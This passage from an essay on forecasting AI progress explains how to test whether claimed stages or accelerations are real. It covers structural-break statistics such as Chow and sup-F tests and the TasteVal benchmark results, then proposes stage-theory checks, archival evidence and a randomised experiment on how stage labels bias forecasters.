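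The slope may not have changed permanently. According to thezvi, the publicly released models alone are consistent with a single jump in scores, with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that pattern, but outsiders know little about them. The newsletter Scheme suggests that one larger training run might explain the jump, in which case the real speed-up would be between 1.2 and 1.5 and superintelligence would arrive around 2030. METR's finding that compute did not grow faster counts against this, though most of the evidence for that finding is redacted.

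METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in the final version. Researchers told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, which a superhuman AI researcher would have to do.

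## How to test which came first

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 fits a stage that *AI 2027* had described a year and a half earlier. The match could have come about in three ways. Research may have sped up, and anyone with the data would have noticed, whether or not they had read the scenario. Readers of the scenario may have expected an acceleration and taken an ambiguous rise in scores for one. Or forecasts like *AI 2027* may have persuaded companies to put more effort into automating research, which then sped up. Most stage models raise the same three possibilities.

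### Three causal paths

A stage could have arisen in three ways, and each leads to different predictions. Analysts may have found the stage in the data. They may instead have taken it from a narrative template and then interpreted the data in light of it. Or people may have made the stage real by acting on it, which then shaped the data.

| Path | Analysts who don't know the story | New measurements from another source | If people stop believing in the stage |
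|---|---|---|---|
| Data to stage | Find about the same boundary | Show the boundary again | The boundary stays in the data |
| Template to stage to reading | Find no boundary, or disagree about its date | Show no boundary there, except by luck | Descriptions change but the data don't |
| Stage to conduct to data | Find about the same boundary | Show it only among people who knew of the stage or had to obey the law | Later data should drift back towards the old pattern |

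Hiding the story from analysts can therefore expose an imposed boundary, but it can't distinguish a discovered boundary from one that people created by acting on it. None of these predictions follow from a stage that people use only for convenience, and they could move its boundary by a year without making any forecast worse.

A famous launch can affect both the data and the story. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, came from a new training method and also gave people a name for a new stage. When the name and the change in the data arrive together, their order is weak evidence of which caused which.

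### Testing a date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published a standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. It compares one straight line through the whole series with separate lines before and after the date. Let RSS₁ be the sum of squared errors around the single line, and RSS₂ the sum around the two lines. With *n* data points and *k* coefficients per line (two here, a level and a slope), the statistic is

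*F* = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂)/*k*) / (RSS₂/(*n* − 2*k*))

The numerator is the error that the split removes per added coefficient, and the denominator is the error that remains per spare data point. If nothing changed at the date, *F* should be close to 1. With 17 data points, it would still exceed 3.8 by chance in one case in twenty, provided the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the series. Ball points out in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?* that a researcher who takes the date from a known feature of the data can find a break where none exists.

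A break date chosen from outside the data can also mislead. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations whose average level jumped after the 100th. The *F* statistic for a break was 377 at the true date, but it was also far above the usual threshold at the 50th observation (13) and the 150th (11). Someone who already believed in a boundary at the 50th observation would have found strong statistical support for it.

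Similarly, a Chow test at ChatGPT's launch in 2022 could give a significant result because the pace changed in 2024. A high *F* at a milestone is weak evidence that the pace changed then until the analyst has tested other dates, as Rafe and Das did with the ordinary months of 2022.

### Searching for the best date

An analyst who has no date in mind can calculate *F* at every possible date and keep the largest value, called sup-*F*. This value needs a higher threshold because testing many dates makes a false alarm more likely. Twelve independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

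In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds for cases where the analyst has searched for the date of the break. They apply to *F* multiplied by the number of coefficients. According to Zivot, the threshold for one coefficient is 3.84 when the date is known and 8.85 when the analyst has searched for it. For ten coefficients, it rises from 18.3 to 27.03. The higher thresholds assume that the search excludes the first and last 15 percent of the series, where too few points lie on one side to identify a break reliably.

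Andrews's thresholds suit long series in which the explanatory variable has no trend. On a chart of AI progress, the explanatory variable is the date, which only goes up, and there may be fewer than 20 models. Zivot notes that a trend changes the thresholds of two related stability tests, so the thresholds for sup-*F* should be chosen with the same care.

A bootstrap avoids the need for the published thresholds by repeating the search on thousands of artificial series with no break. To make each series, the analyst fits a single line to the real series, draws at random from the errors around it, and adds the drawn errors to the line. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest *F* is at least as large as that of the real series.

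This simple version treats each error as independent, which may not be true of AI models. Companies build new models on the methods of old ones, so one unusually good model could keep several successors above the trend line. A lasting shock like this can look like a broken trend. The econometrician Bruce Hansen, in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001), counts tests that tell the two apart among the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years. An analyst can also redraw runs of neighbouring errors together, but 17 models provide very few runs.

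Even a well-calibrated search can't show that a change was sudden. In another of Zivot's simulations, the slope drifted in small random steps through all 200 observations, so there was no single break. The search still put the break at the 77th observation, with a sup-*F* of 113.

### Two measures of the same experiments

For example, *TasteVal*, by the organisation P-Zero Research, applies this kind of search to two measures of the same experiments. In each run, an AI model designs experiments on one of eight machine-learning problems and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, carries out the experiments. Each run has 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem is the standard.

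The compute multiplier compares the chip time that the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of how long they took, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Measure | Plotted against | Sup-*F* | p-value | Doubling before the break | Doubling after it |
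|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | Release date | 26.5 | below 0.001 | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Compute multiplier | ECI score | 14.5 | 0.003 | 15.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Performance multiplier | Release date | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months throughout | no break adopted |

The strongest candidate for both measures was the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Chow's formula roughly reproduces the highest figure in the table, 26.5. Among the 17 frontier models, one line explains 82 percent of the variation in the compute multiplier and two lines explain 96 percent. *F* is therefore ((0.18 − 0.04)/2) / (0.04/13), or about 23, and rounding can account for the difference.

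The performance multiplier shows how much the search matters. If someone had named GPT-5.2's release date in advance, an *F* of 7.2 would have given a p-value of about 0.008, assuming errors that follow a bell curve. Most researchers would call that strong evidence. When the date is instead chosen by searching through about a dozen, the same break in the same data has a p-value of 0.12.

Plotting the compute multiplier against the ECI tests whether skill at designing experiments grew faster than general ability. If both sped up together, the break should disappear from this chart. The break is weaker there but still clear.

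A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the performance multiplier grew steadily, because its growth could have a smaller break that is undetectable with only 17 models. The same improvement also produces different numbers on the two measures. A 10 percent gain in the performance multiplier went with a gain of about 20 percent in the compute multiplier between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and about 50 percent between GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

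A likely reason is that experts improve slowly towards the end of their 40 hours, so for a model near the expert's level, a slightly better solution can save many hours. Part of the break may therefore come from converting scores into hours, just as a ten-step task can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump.

The study also changes its point of comparison. It compares the oldest models with GPT-4, later ones with the human experts, and the newest with Opus 5.0, then converts all the results to one scale. This change could itself create a bend, so the researchers also compared every model directly with the experts and tried several other variations. In all but one of these, at least 91 percent of the redrawn samples still had a break. The exception left out the two newest models, which reduced the share to 82 percent.

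The date of the break is less certain than the change of pace. When the researchers resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48 percent of samples and on GPT-5.4 in 20 percent. Only six frontier models in the study are older than GPT-5.2, so the earlier, slower trend is also very uncertain, and its doubling time could be anywhere from 6.6 to 54 months.

Projected dates for superintelligence depend heavily on whether the faster trend continues. When the researchers ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model with their estimate of 4.6 ECI points per doubling instead of about 8, the median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, and it assumes that skill on small, easily scored problems grows at the same rate as skill in frontier research.

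### How soon a real change shows up

Forecasters also need to know how long a real acceleration would take to appear in the data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI simulated models whose ability rises steadily until 2027 and twice as fast after that. A typical simulation has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Epoch AI scores each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discards scores too close to 0 or 100 percent. It then tests whether the method can detect the acceleration from the remaining scores.

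With moderate noise, detection came within two to three months. Noise made the biggest difference. Raising it eightfold, from the lowest level to the highest, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, its false-alarm rate averaged 38 percent and ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration, a positive result raises that probability to only 40 percent at the average false-alarm rate. The result would be 64 percent at the lowest rate and 32 percent at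 the highest.

The false alarms arise partly because the method searches for the best date without using a stricter threshold to account for the search. It reports an acceleration whenever the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a chosen ratio. Epoch AI calls the approach "ad hoc" and recommends using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. A bootstrap threshold should reduce the false alarms, though it would probably also delay detection. The simulated scores also presumably follow the S-shaped curve that the method assumes. If real scores don't, the method could make further errors that wouldn't appear in the simulations.

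On real data from 2023 onwards, the method put a break in April 2024, when the pace rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was just short of Epoch AI's twofold threshold. With the sparser data from earlier years included, the increase was about 1.7-fold. A monitoring system with a strict twofold rule would therefore have missed the 2024 speed-up, and it would also often report accelerations that never happened.

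### Stages or slices of a continuum

A break test can show that the pace changed, but a stage model may also claim that the periods differ in kind. Psychologists have argued over a similar claim about health behaviour. Some theories hold, for example, that people pass through distinct stages on the way to giving up smoking. Critics think people simply become more ready to quit, and that the supposed stages are arbitrary divisions of a continuous scale. Sutton, in *Stages*, uses Albert Bandura's term "pseudostages" for such divisions.

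*Stage Theories of Health Behavior* (Weinstein, Rothman and Sutton, 1998) lists four defining properties of a stage theory: it sorts people into categories, the categories are ordered, people in the same category face similar barriers to change, and people in different categories face different barriers. The barriers distinguish stages from arbitrary divisions, since even a ruler can be divided into ordered categories.

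A stage model should at least classify cases consistently. In one study of smokers, 49 percent of the people one method put in the earliest stage were in the next stage under another method. AI researchers could check their own stages by giving several analysts written definitions, along with descriptions of models with names and dates removed, and asking them to assign each model to a stage. If the analysts disagree about most of the models near a boundary, the definitions are too vague to locate it.

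The order of stages can be true merely by definition. A widely used questionnaire placed smokers in the "preparation" stage only if they had tried to quit in the past year, so nobody could be in that stage before a first attempt. Similarly, if "deployment" means use after release, no model can reach deployment before release, even if the company already uses it internally. Testing the order requires several histories. Researchers could check whether different developers, or different industries that adopt AI, go through the stages in the same order. But companies copy each other, so ten companies would provide much less evidence than ten independent cases.

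Sutton also objects to arbitrary time limits. The theory behind that questionnaire usually separates "action" from "maintenance" at six months, but another period might work just as well. He recommends defining stages by events, such as a decision to change or the setting of a quit date. For AI, an event that changes what limits progress, such as the first large training run to use a new method, would be a better choice than a product launch.

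An experiment on testing homes for radon, a radioactive gas, shows how to check whether the barriers differ. Some people received a treatment about the risk, and others received one that reduced the effort of ordering a test. *Experimental evidence for stages of health behavior change* (1998) reports that the risk treatment was relatively better at getting undecided people to decide to test, while the low-effort treatment was relatively better at getting orders from people who had already decided to test. If the two groups had only been at different points on one scale of readiness, the treatments' relative effects should have been about the same in both.

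AI researchers could adapt this design to test the claim that reasoning models began a new stage. They would take base models of, say, eight sizes and make two copies of each. One copy would get more ordinary training, and the other would get reasoning training that uses the same amount of compute. Then they would compare the two copies on new problems.

If there is a real boundary, the kind of training that works better should switch fairly abruptly from ordinary to reasoning training at a certain level of ability. On a continuum, the advantage would shift gradually. If one kind of training worked better at every size, there would be no sign of different barriers. The experiment needs models of many sizes because any gradual change looks like two stages when only a small model and a large one are compared. The units used to measure ability don't affect which kind of training works better,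 but they might affect how abrupt the switch looks.

Sutton also recommends following people over time to see which factors predict each transition. For AI, researchers would record each developer's training compute, data and spending on reasoning, then check whether different factors predict progress on each side of a stage boundary. If one equation predicts progress equally well on both sides, dividing the process into stages adds nothing. The main obstacle is that developers keep most of these records private.

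### Checking the archive

None of these tests shows what a forecaster had in mind before looking at the data, but dated documents sometimes do. A researcher can look for the earliest text that names the boundary and find out when the data said to support it became available. They can also check whether anyone changed the boundary's date, its definition or the choice of data in between.

A boundary that someone named before the data existed may still be real. If Rostow's take-off dates had passed Kuznets's test, having named them first would have counted strongly in his favour, because predicting a break is harder than finding one afterwards. A boundary is suspect when someone names it first and then changes the data or the definition to make it fit. Rostow came close to this when he retreated from national totals to leading industries after the totals had failed to support him.

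An analyst who named a boundary after seeing the data may have tried many measures and dates and published only the most striking result. An archive can help reveal this if it contains a dated plan or the abandoned analyses. Public code also helps. Epoch AI has published the code for its benchmark method, so an outsider with old copies of the data could repeat the search as it would have looked on a given day.

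The simulations of detection time can also help show whether an idea came before the data. If a twofold acceleration takes two or three months to appear in benchmark scores, anyone who announces a new era in the week of a launch must be relying on something other than the trend in those scores. They may know how the company trained the model, or they may already have been expecting a turning point.

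*TasteVal* shows that the answer can be mixed. *AI 2027* had made research taste an important part of its forecast before P-Zero Research measured it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, supported the benchmark's design. The idea that taste was worth measuring may well have come partly from that forecast. But a search found the December 2025 break, and it falls 15 months before the scenario's first milestone, the superhuman coder of March 2027.

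The researchers also give reasons for using the compute multiplier as their headline measure. It is in units that forecasters can use, old scores don't change when new models arrive, and it can still measure models that outperform the experts. These reasons are sensible regardless of the results. A plan written before the first runs would show that the researchers didn't choose this measure for its more dramatic break.

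Archives are incomplete because people don't write down everything they think. A forecaster may have absorbed the idea of a takeoff from novels or colleagues years before using the word. An early document can therefore show that the story came first, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the data came first.

### Following a stage into conduct

Legal thresholds provide the clearest test of whether a stage changed what people did. If developers are avoiding a legal limit on training compute, there should be more models just below the limit and fewer just above it than in a smooth distribution. This pattern should begin only after developers learn of the law, and it should be absent among developers whom the law doesn't cover. If legislators later move the threshold, the gap should move with it, whereas a gap with a technical cause, such as the typical size of a computing cluster,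 would stay where it was.

Shared expectations are much harder to test. If a boom follows a rise in investment, the money may have caused it, or investors may have noticed improvements that would have led to a boom anyway. An unfounded rumour would make a better test, because no real improvement could explain both the investment and the later growth. Researchers could compare companies that received money because of the rumour with similar companies that didn't.

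### A randomised experiment with labels

Researchers could test whether stage labels lead people to see boundaries by giving forecasters the same data with different labels. They might use a dozen series, including real AI measures, measures from other fields, and simulations with either a known break or no break. They would hold back the last year of each series. They would also remove its name and change its dates and units, because a forecaster who recognised the ECI might remember when o1-preview came out.

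Each forecaster would see each series only once, in one of four versions, chosen at random. The first has no labels. The second has labels such as "foundation", "crisis" and "take-off" at the boundaries that published analyses chose, or at the built-in breaks of a simulation. A third, shuffled version has the same labels at random dates. The fourth has plain letters at those random dates, to separate the effect of a story from the effect of any line on a chart. Simulations without a break have no true boundary to label, so researchers would leave out the second version.

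Forecasters would mark as many boundaries as they see, or none. They would then give a median forecast for the hidden year and a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the true value.

The main outcome is the pull of the labels, which is the share of people who mark a boundary within, say, three months of a shuffled label minus the share who mark one near the same date on the unlabelled chart. If the shares are 30 and 20 percent, the pull is 10 percentage points. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level requires about 290 people in each group, each judging one series. Fewer people could judge several series each, but the analysis would have to allow for the similarity between one person's answers.

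The other outcome is accuracy on the hidden data. For the median, researchers can measure the error on a log scale, so that forecasts of twice and half the true value count as equally wrong. For the 80 percent range, a standard scoring rule adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better, so forecasters can't do well by giving very wide ranges.

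| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People mark the same boundaries in every version | They take boundaries from the data |
| Marks move towards shuffled labels | A label alone can lead people to see a boundary |
| Story names have a stronger pull than plain letters | The story adds something to the effect of a line on the chart |
| True labels improve forecasts, while shuffled labels don't | The published boundaries contain useful information |
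| True labels attract marks but don't improve forecasts | The labels may still be convenient, but they don't help predict this series |

A strong pull of the labels on participants wouldn't always be a mistake, because someone who assumes that an expert placed the labels has a good reason to take them into account. Researchers should therefore tell half of the participants that some labels are random. If the pull is about as strong with this warning as without it, trust in experts is a less likely explanation.

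The researchers should choose the real series by a written rule before testing any of them for breaks, and publish the rule with the rest of their plan. If they included only series with famous breaks, true labels would look more useful than they usually are.

Even a strong pull would show only that labels can have this effect. Showing that a particular forecaster, such as Rostow, got his dates from a story would still require archival evidence.

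A further version could test whether stage labels change how people act. Participants would divide money among several projects, and each project would grow faster the more money it received. If a randomly assigned "take-off" label led people to invest more in a project, its growth would speed up after they saw the label. An analyst who looked only at the finished series would then find a real break at a date the researchers had picked at random.
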